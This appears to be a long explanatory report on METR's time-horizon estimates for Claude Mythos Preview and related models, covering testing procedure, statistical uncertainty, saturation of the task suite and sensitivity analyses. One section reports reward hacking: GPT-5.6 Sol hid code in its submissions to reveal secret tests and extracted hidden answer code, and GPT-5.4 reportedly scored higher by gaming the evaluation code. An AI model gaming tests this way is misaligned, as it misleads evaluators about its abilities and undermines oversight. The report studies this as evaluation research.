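The interval leaves out errors that every draw shares. METR fits a logistic curve to every draw, so the interval doesn't reflect how the horizon would change with a different curve. The draws contain only tasks that METR has already built, which include no 60-hour projects and no work that depends on colleagues. They also use the same human times, including researchers' guesses about task length. METR estimates that 80% of these guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. If the guesses for the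 longest tasks are mostly too high, they are too high in all 10,000 draws, and METR will overestimate the horizon without the interval getting any wider.

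## How the model was tested and what METR published

Before METR can fit a curve, it has to get a new model running properly on its tasks and check that the passes it records are real. METR says this typically takes at least one to two weeks per model. For Claude Mythos Preview, it had to do this within its limited window in March 2026.

### From access to a scored attempt

METR first connects the model to its own systems and learns how the model behaves. With an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and work around quirks in a new programming interface. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the data, because some of METR's tasks are private.

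Access to an unreleased model can also come with legal conditions. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

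Next, METR chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs its step-by-step work on a task. Options include simple designs such as ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, and then runs it on a larger test set. The two sets are separate because adjusting the scaffold on the test tasks could raise the score without improving the model's performance on other work.

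METR's change of testing software in January 2026 gives some idea of how much the setup affects results. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 minutes to 270. Some of this is chance variation between runs. But two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

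On the test set, METR starts six independent runs for each task, about 1,000 in all. Each run continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. METR says the batch should take about a day, but it often has to restart runs because its infrastructure fails or a task needs fixing. Afterward, it checks whether the model had enough tokens, since a model that runs out partway through a task may look less capable than it is.

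The last step is a search for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to rescore.

### How much depends on the cheating rule

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It normally scores such a run as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

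Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold, and its estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

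Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

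The rule can also change which model has the longer horizon. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item by Smith, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and about 13 hours if cheating counted as success. That would have moved it from less than half the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to slightly above it.

### An early version, tested for risk assessment

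METR doesn't test every important model. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own, and its work on Mythos in March was for a risk assessment. In May, its results page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, so the chart was not a complete ranking of the best models.

METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the figure. METR added Mythos to its page a month after Anthropic announced the model, when most people still couldn't use it, so METR evidently counted the model as public before it was generally available.

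The page labels the model "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", but many readers overlooked the word "early". Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, pointed out that METR tested a checkpoint, or saved version, from before the release. Barry thinks it was "notably less capable" than the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. He added that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also used the early version for its first published results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the much stronger version that Project Glasswing's participants received in April.

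METR's figure therefore probably understates the time horizon of the model that companies were using by May. The size of the gap is unclear because the evidence for it comes largely from cybersecurity tests, and a model that improves at hacking may not improve equally across METR's mix of software tasks.

### What "at least 16 hours" means

METR estimated that the early version had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval includes values below 16 hours, so the two parts of this result seem at first to conflict.

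METR's data contain a point estimate of about 17 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. METR reported "at least 16 hours" instead, because it has too few tasks longer than 16 hours to give precise figures above that length. The phrase means that the best estimate is above 16 hours, though METR did not rule out a shorter horizon. Its chart used the more careful wording "likely at least 16 hours".

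The difference between 16 and 17 hours is trivial, but other people would have used a published figure of 17 in their forecasts. According to The Decoder, METR told readers that measurements in this range were not robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolations. METR leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its own trend line, a rule that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, adopts for its projections. Mythos therefore had no direct effect on METR's estimate of how quickly horizons double, even though many people took its dot on the chart as evidence that progress had sped up.

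METR also said that its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. Such a model would pass tasks that the others fail, which would show that it was better but not by how much.

The Mythos result is awkward to use in a risk assessment. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release mainly needs to know what it can't do, which requires an upper limit, and the upper end of the Mythos interval is 55 hours. METR had the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on Sol's time horizon.

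### Mythos beside the other leading models

The table shows METR's estimates on the TH1.1 suite for Mythos and five models that came before it.

| Model | Added to METR's page | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours | 55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
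| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 5.8 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) gives the 50% figures for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as revised in March, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. METR had originally put them at 5.3 and 6.6 hours. According to METR (2026), the mistake had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons. The table's 80% figures for these two models predate the correction, so they are probably a little too low. METR published the Mythos result after the correction.

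Mythos had the longest horizon at both success rates, but its lead was clearer at 80%. Its 80% horizon was just over twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next best, and about 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6. At 50%, its point estimate was only about 1.4 times that of Opus 4.6. The 80% result is also more reliable, because METR has many more tasks of around three hours than of 16 hours or more.

The fitted curves show where the improvement lies. A 50% horizon of 17 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours imply a slope of about 0.8 for Mythos, compared with 0.6 for Opus 4.6. Putting these values into METR's formula gives the following predicted success rates:

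| Human time | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview (early) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 76% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 51% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 39% |

Mythos should fail one-hour tasks about half as often as Opus 4.6, but the two models are almost level on tasks of 30 hours. The headline about two-day tasks drew attention to the part of the curve where METR had the least evidence and where Mythos had the smallest measured advantage. (The lack of long tasks could itself be hiding a larger one.)

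### Overlapping intervals

The 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The interval for Mythos, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies inside it. These two ranges alone don't establish whether Mythos was better.

That would be too pessimistic, because both models took the same test. As METR explained when it compared its old and new suites, each interval shows how much an estimate might change if METR built an entirely new set of tasks. An unusually easy set would raise both models' horizons.

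The best way to compare the models would be to create thousands of imaginary test suites, as METR does for its intervals, calculate both horizons on each one and record the ratio between them. As a rough estimate based on the published intervals, the Mythos horizon could be from 0.3 to 7 times that of Opus 4.6 if the two models had taken unrelated tests. If the errors in the two horizons have a correlation of 0.73, the figure the 2025 paper found between models' results on METR's tasks, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 3.4 times. These estimates treat the lopsided intervals as symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and use a correlation from older models, so the exact limits don't mean much.

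Even the narrower range includes 1, where the two horizons are equal. The case that Mythos was the stronger model therefore depends more on its results on tasks of a few hours than on its 50% horizon.

### The first model to pass the threshold

Mythos was the first model whose point estimate on METR's chart was above 16 hours, though the true horizons of earlier models might also have been that long. The interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, and the interval for Opus 4.5, measured in late 2025 on the smaller original suite, extended past 20. METR published specific estimates for both models because their point estimates were below 16 hours.

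The threshold is therefore a rule about what METR reports, and the measurements do not suddenly become unreliable there. The interval for the Mythos estimate of 17 hours, 8.5 to 55 hours, is proportionally narrower than the interval for an estimate of 12 hours, 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 6.5 times the lower end for Mythos, compared with about 13 times for the other estimate. One likely reason is that the Mythos curve is steeper, so a small error in its height moves the crossing point less.

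Nguyen and Fithian noted in October that the public chart ended with Mythos. METR reported Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours in a separate post the month after Mythos. That figure was well below the threshold, but METR trusted it no more than the alternative estimates of 71 and 270 hours.

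## Why the tasks ran out at about 16 hours

METR had too few tasks that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol fail, which partly explains both the wide interval for Mythos Preview and the conflicting figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly passes, which set a lower limit on the estimate, and tasks that it mostly fails, which set an upper limit. Lee describes this as bracketing a model's capabilities.

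METR could put a good lower bound on Mythos's time horizon but almost no upper bound, because only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The longest take about 30 hours. One of these is to fix the program that steers a four-wheeled robot so that the robot follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

### A floor without a ceiling

When most benchmarks saturate, scores cluster near full marks. Lee's example is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have little room to rise.

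METR's scale has no maximum score, so saturation shows up as a widening confidence interval. The estimate keeps rising with each better model, but the upper end of the interval rises much faster because the model fails too few tasks to constrain it.

The curve for Mythos shows how far short the tasks fell. These predictions use METR's formula with a 50% horizon of 17 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours:

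| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 17 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours (METR's longest tasks) | 39% |
| 93 hours | 20% |
| 250 hours | 10% |

Mythos should pass almost two in five attempts at METR's longest tasks. METR would need tasks of about 93 hours, three times as long as any in the suite, to see it fail four times in five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour, reached that failure rate on tasks of roughly four to six hours, which were well within the suite's range.

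The exact slope makes little difference here. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos's 80% horizon at four hours rather than 3.1. That would make the curve steeper, but the predicted success rate at 30 hours would still be 37%.

A shallow curve also makes it hard to tell good models apart. Suppose each of the five long tasks takes 22 hours, roughly the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale. A model with the Mythos curve should pass 2.2 of them on average, and one with the same slope and twice the horizon should pass 2.9. Doubling the horizon adds less than one task, and the result could shift by that much depending on which five tasks METR happened to have.

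That is why METR would not vouch for precise comparisons or extrapolations in this range, although it said the suite could still identify a much stronger model. A model with ten times the horizon of Mythos should pass about ten more of the 31 tasks that METR rates at eight hours or more, if most of those tasks take about ten hours. METR would notice a difference of that size but couldn't tell whether the new horizon was 100 hours or 300.

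### If one task had gone the other way

Models tend to pass either every attempt at a task or none, so a small change in ability or in a task's instructions can turn a failed task into a passed one. Even one such change matters when there are only five long tasks.

An estimate based on the five tasks alone would be very unstable. The Mythos curve predicts an average success rate of about 45% on them. If Mythos passed one more task, that rate would rise to 65%, and a curve with the same slope through that point would cross 50% at about 47 hours. If it failed one more, the rate would fall to 25% and the crossing point to about six hours.

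The other 223 tasks limit how far one long task can move the estimate. As a rough check, suppose the 131 tasks between about a minute and eight hours are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale. If one long task changes from all failures to all passes, and METR refits both the horizon and the slope, the estimate rises from 17 hours to about 21. The opposite change lowers it to about 14. A task with no similar tasks in the suite carries more weight, so changing its results would move the estimate to roughly 23 or 13 hours.

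Joel Becker, a METR researcher, gave Lee a wider range for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR then put at 14.5 hours. He said that adding or removing one task might have produced an estimate of eight hours or 20. The curve for Opus 4.6 was shallower than the one for Mythos, so a single task could plausibly move its horizon further.

One unlucky task therefore can't explain an interval as wide as 8.5 to 55 hours, which reflects METR's resampling of many tasks at once.

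### The warnings before Mythos

METR first ran into this problem in December 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval extended past 20 hours. In January, METR enlarged the suite with more long tasks. The estimate rose slightly, to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed, as METR had hoped, to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

The improvement lasted about a month. In February, METR measured Opus 4.6, and the upper end of the interval jumped to 66 hours. METR had warned in the same January announcement that even the larger suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and said it was prioritizing harder ones. In its February report, it added that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less.

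METR's staff tried to stop people from reading too much into the new estimate for Opus 4.6. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein wrote on Twitter, in a remark Lee quoted in his April article. Lee noted that the estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. A jump like that can make progress seem to be accelerating, and readers had to hover over the dot on the chart to see how uncertain the estimate was.

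Two METR employees, writing in their own names, gave counts showing that few of METR's tasks were still hard for AI models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* covers the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, leaving five it never solved, but it solved only four reliably.

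METR had already called its task suite nearly saturated when it tested Mythos in March. These warnings were reason to expect a lower bound rather than a precise figure for a stronger model.

### Thin coverage and public topics

In December 2025, shash42 had already complained, in a post about gaming the METR plot, that few tasks lay between one and four hours, where the leading models of 2025 had their horizons. The topics of those tasks were also public. A company that trained its model heavily on the same topics could raise the model's horizon by a lot, perhaps without meaning to, and without making it much better at other software work.

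METR later tested a related worry by leaving out the fully public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most models had similar 50% horizons with and without them. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to about seven. METR traced the drop to the model's high scores on the RE-Bench research problems, and those scores appeared legitimate.

This test can't settle shash42's complaint, because a developer who knows a private task's topic can still train for it. But the result for Opus 4.6 supports the point about thin coverage. An estimate that depends so much on the five RE-Bench tasks is fragile even if nobody has cheated. Coverage was even thinner for Mythos, because there are fewer tasks above 16 hours than there were around the horizons of the 2025 models.

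### Why long tasks are scarce

METR's obvious remedy was to write more long tasks. Lee suggests tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, which would keep the method useful for at least a couple more years. But METR had trouble finding suitable work, timing people on it and scoring the results by computer.

Suitable tasks become rarer as they get longer, because few two-week projects are as self-contained and indivisible as METR requires. A programmer on such a project usually asks colleagues questions, waits for decisions and often finds that the goal has changed. Removing all of this makes the task fair to a model but less like the real job. A METR researcher argued on the forum LessWrong that longer tasks are both harder to build and less valid, so at some point the time horizon in its original form won't be worth maintaining.

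Timing people is slow and expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Many programmers would have to quit their jobs to make time for it.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its earlier baseliners, 3,200 hours would cost $160,000 to $320,000. But only about half of the attempts in the original study succeeded. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the cost doubles, and the bonuses that Witkin describes could bring the total to about $960,000 at the top rate. A million dollars is therefore plausible, but near the upper end of what METR's past rates imply.

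The third difficulty is automatic grading. A program can easily check whether someone has found a password, but grading a large piece of software is harder because the program has to accept every good solution and reject work that merely passes the tests. METR had trouble with this even on its existing tasks and had to repair or remove some of them in January 2026.

One way around the problem is to have a model rebuild an existing program, because the original's output shows what the copy should produce. METR and Epoch AI tried this in the MirrorCode benchmark, which Epoch reported on in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that Epoch believes would take a human engineer weeks. But a METR employee said on LessWrong that these tasks were less representative than those in METR's suite, and that models had seemingly saturated part of the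 benchmark while METR and Epoch were still developing it.

### Is a 20-hour task hard to make?

Some people on LessWrong wondered why METR didn't just pay for more tasks. A contributor who had written a task of about 20 hours for METR said it was "pretty easy" and took less than 20 hours to make. Most of the effort went into meeting METR's format and into finding and managing a tester. The contributor compared the work to designing a game with no graphics that doesn't need to be fun. Many people would be willing to do it for a couple of thousand dollars per task.

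METR's staff answered the same question differently in other forum discussions. One researcher wrote that METR had spent several researcher-years on the human baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench, and that the set was still incomplete. Another employee said long tasks were hard to make for reasons besides money.

The contributor and METR's staff were mostly talking about different stages of the work. The contributor doubted that writing tasks could be what held METR back, while METR's staff put more emphasis on finding out how long the tasks take people. An invented puzzle of about 20 hours is of little use for measuring a time horizon until METR knows whether it takes people 10 hours or 40. METR's contradictory estimates for the two versions of one HCAST task show how easily such estimates can go wrong.

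The contributor has a point about supply. If tasks are cheap to write, METR could commission many, discard the poor ones and time people only on the best. After its fundraising in 2026, METR could also easily afford a million dollars for baselines. Time was the bigger constraint. A single attempt at a 160-hour task takes a programmer four full working weeks, and METR also has to recruit that person, check the task and repeat the process when the attempt fails.

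METR's researchers were therefore looking for ways to avoid timing people on tasks. One is to have AI models estimate how long tasks would take people, with the estimates calibrated against tasks whose times are known. Another is to study records of ordinary work. The researcher who described these options expected that METR might soon be able to tell whether AI was making its users ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon was above 200 hours.

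AI companies face the same shortage of hard tests. Anthropic had used test results to show that earlier models lacked the abilities that would trigger ASL-4, a stricter level of its safety policy. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so the company asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. They said no. A survey can cover work that no program can grade, but outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's survey of its own employees.

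### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR extended its scale on 20 November 2026, six months after the Mythos result. Kinniment and colleagues described this in a report whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to capabilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The longer tasks are known as TH2.

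With longer tasks, METR can see where a model begins to fail, which it could not do for Mythos. But to state the result in hours, it also has to know how long those tasks take people, and it already relied on estimates for most of the long tasks in TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to difficulty estimation and baselining.

The new tasks put at least one later model well beyond the old limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or around 40 hours. That is longer than any task in TH1.1. The report also fits a prediction in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which said after the Opus 4.6 result that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end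 of 2026.

"At least 16 hours" is still the figure used for Mythos Preview. Press accounts of the November update focus on newer models such as Astra, and Naam's article, published the same day, still ends its version of METR's older chart with Mythos. Astra's success on week-long tasks doesn't show whether the early version of Mythos would have passed them in March.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgment, because AI research involves many decisions that no program can check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

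Such work is difficult to place on a time-horizon chart because METR needs a human completion time and a clear pass mark for every task. Two good researchers may disagree about whether a proposed evaluation is worth running, and they may need months to find out who was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He thought researchers would need to do much more work to understand how models perform on open-ended tasks.

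## How much the estimate depends on the analysis

On 20 March 2026, seven weeks before it published the Mythos result, METR released a note on how much its time-horizon estimates would change under other reasonable analyses. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but the results generally stayed within the published confidence intervals. The note focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was the most sensitive to these choices. It has no results for Mythos. Mythos was even closer to the upper limit of the task suite, so errors in the longest tasks should matter at least as much for it. But some of the effects on Opus 4.6 came from that model's unusually shallow success curve, and Mythos has a steeper one.

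### A mistake in the fitting code

METR wrote the note after finding an error in its code. Until 3 March, the program that fitted the success curves scored each curve by how probable it made the results, then subtracted a penalty equal to the square of the slope. It therefore chose a steeper curve only if that curve fitted noticeably better. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise in the data, but METR concluded that it had no good reason to use one here.

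The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of METR's tasks are much shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results fix the height of its curve at task lengths well below the 50% point. A shallower curve falls from that height to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the same flattening shortens the estimate. The mistake therefore made progress look a little faster than it was. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

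The Mythos estimate postdates the correction, but anything else that flattens a strong model's curve will still lengthen its 50% horizon.

### Other curves

Careless failures on easy tasks have this effect, and excluding them lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to nine. METR tried 11 alternatives that handle such failures differently. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a one-in-200 chance of failure. Others use a curve that approaches certainty more slowly, or average the success rates of tasks of similar length instead of fitting a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

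The best-supported alternative to METR's standard method fits a single slope for all AI models instead of a separate slope for each. METR compared methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family from the others, and the shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed this, finding that the shared slope beat the standard method on 11 of 12 measures of prediction quality. METR's figures imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours.

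The same change would probably do little to Mythos. The figures for Opus 4.6, whose own slope is 0.6, imply a much steeper shared slope of about 0.84. Mythos already has a slope of about 0.8, so its horizon should stay near 17 hours. Its lead over Opus 4.6 would then grow from about 1.4 times to about 2 times, which fits better with its 2.7-times lead at the 80% horizon. A 35% reduction for the choice of curve is therefore probably too large for Mythos, though this is a calculation from published figures and only a new fit to the data could confirm it.

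METR did not adopt the shared slope for its chart. Its April results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro imply slopes of about 0.75 and 1, so it was still fitting a separate slope for each model.

### Leaving out the public tasks

The instructions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks: one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Each comes with a request not to train AI models on it. When METR left these tasks out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while those of most other models changed by at most 5% to 10%, up or down.

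Most of the difference came from four RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 had improved greatly over its predecessor:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

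Opus 4.5 already passed the fifth task every time. Removing RE-Bench excludes some of Opus 4.6's best results on eight-hour tasks, the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR asked Anthropic about this, and the company said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR's own simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench material. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, and simple checks could miss subtler exposure. But a real strength in optimization is a plausible explanation, since Anthropic's model card reports that the model also did well on other tasks that involve optimizing a program or a training run.

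Nobody has published a private-task figure for Mythos, and Anthropic's answer was about Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 had already mastered or nearly mastered all but one of the public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't always pass. Unless it had become worse at the tasks Opus 4.5 always passed, the public tasks left almost no room for a later model to improve, so the rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 17 for Mythos must have come mostly from private tasks. Leaked answers could have inflated both horizons, but they can't easily explain the difference between them.

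### Errors in the human times

METR is least sure about the effect of errors in the human completion times, which its analysis treats as exact. It estimates that 80% of single human baseline attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four.

Such errors inflate the top of the scale even if people overestimate as often as they underestimate. Suppose a suite has ten tasks that really take eight hours and one that really takes 32. If a tenth of all guesses are at least four times too long, an average of one eight-hour task will be labeled 32 hours or more. The 32-hour task has an even chance of getting such a label, so a task with that label is twice as likely to be an eight-hour task as the 32-hour one. A model that passes a mislabeled eight-hour task gets credit for a task at least four times as long.

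The 80% horizon moves the other way. If someone underestimates how long a hard task takes, a model's failure on it looks like a failure on a fairly short task. That lowers the curve in the range where the model would otherwise seem reliable.

METR's simpler correction was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, and METR takes this as a sign that tasks with greatly overestimated lengths aren't responsible for the long horizons. The result is only partly reassuring, because a ten-hour horizon comes from extending the curve beyond all the data when the longest task is counted as eight hours. The cap also doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task labeled as six.

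The second correction, called simulation-extrapolation or SIMEX, estimates what the horizon would be if the human times contained no noise. METR added random errors to those times, refitted the curve on 200 altered datasets at each noise level, and measured how quickly the horizon rose as noise increased. It then extended that trend back to zero noise. Adding as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 by more than half on average. Removing the existing noise would lower the original estimate by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

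METR combined this correction with several curves and with the private tasks. The uncorrected figures below are worked back from the percentage changes METR reported.

| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 hours | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | About 11 hours | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
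| Logistic with a shared slope | About 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | About 11 hours | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The corrected figures for all tasks are within about an hour of one another, so much of the disagreement between the curves seems to come from how noise in the human times affects each one. The shared-slope estimate was already close to the corrected figure because errors in one model's results can't flatten that model's curve alone.

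METR warns against relying on the exact numbers. Adding the same amount of noise sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR can't rule out any true reduction between zero and 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction did not substantially change the 50% horizon.

It may also be too large. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, distinguishes two kinds of error in human times. In the first, the recorded time is the true time plus a random mistake, as when METR happens to hire a slow baseliner. In the second, the true times scatter around the recorded one, as when an expert gives several tasks the length that is typical of their kind. With the second kind, tasks labeled 20 hours do take 20 hours on average, and the 50% horizon needs little or no correction. But adding noise raises the estimate with either kind, so we can't tell from a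 rising line which one is present.

Zhao proves this for a measure of how an AI's risk of failure changes during a task, but the same problem applies to time horizons. It is most serious for the longest tasks, because researchers guessed most of their lengths from similar work. The source of the human times affects some conclusions. Zhao found signs of a rising risk of failure for nine of ten leading models when using the full TH1.1 suite, but for none of them when using only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

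### Whether each doubling means the same

Nguyen and Fithian applied two methods to the results of 26 AI models and found the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The first method replaces METR's straight line with a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) shared by all the models. The second also uses item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, so that two one-hour tasks can differ. It accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated attempts at the same task.

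They held out about a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Both methods did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models, the difference was too small to be sure of.

Those six models are in the flat stretch. An increase in horizon from four minutes to 15 is nearly two doublings on METR's chart, but on Nguyen and Fithian's curves the model with the longer horizon is only slightly more likely to pass a task of any given length. Counting doublings since GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, therefore overstates how much models improved during the early doublings.

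Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to straight, so the nearly two doublings between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos should be of similar size. Nguyen and Fithian plot Mythos but give no separate figure for it. They also warn that the relationship may not hold beyond 30 hours, where longer tasks might again be hardly any harder, or suddenly much harder.

Nguyen and Fithian's second method gives each AI model an ability score without converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be more reliable as a ranking of models by ability than as a measure of that ability in hours.

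### The 80% horizon

The choice of statistical model matters even more at an 80% success rate. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also used item response theory and estimated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. An AI model with an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty has a lower chance on a random task of the same length, because the hard tasks reduce the average more than the easy ones raise it. At 50%, the horizon is the same whether it is defined by a task of average difficulty or by a random task.

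Thomas Kwa, the main author of METR's original paper, replied that METR's method is already closer to the random-task definition because it fits the curve to attempts at all the tasks of a given length. Moss accepted that describing METR's figures as horizons for average tasks had been wrong. But the estimates still differed widely. For what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa put METR's 80% horizon at 42 minutes and Moss's at about 110 minutes for an average task and five minutes for a random one.

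Alexander Barry, who had built a similar model for METR, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the gap came from Moss's pooling of tasks with measured and guessed lengths, which made bad guesses look like real differences in difficulty. That seems likely to explain part of the gap, though neither he nor Moss had tested this. Mythos's 80% horizon is about three hours, and there are far more tasks close to that length than to its 50% horizon. But the 80% horizon depends more on how the analysis handles tasks of unequal difficulty.

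### What the changes would do to Mythos

The table applies the proportional changes found for other models to Mythos's point estimate of 17 hours. It gives a sense of scale but can't replace a new analysis.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on other models' 50% horizons | Mythos with the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | Up 28% to 47% | 22 to 25 hours |
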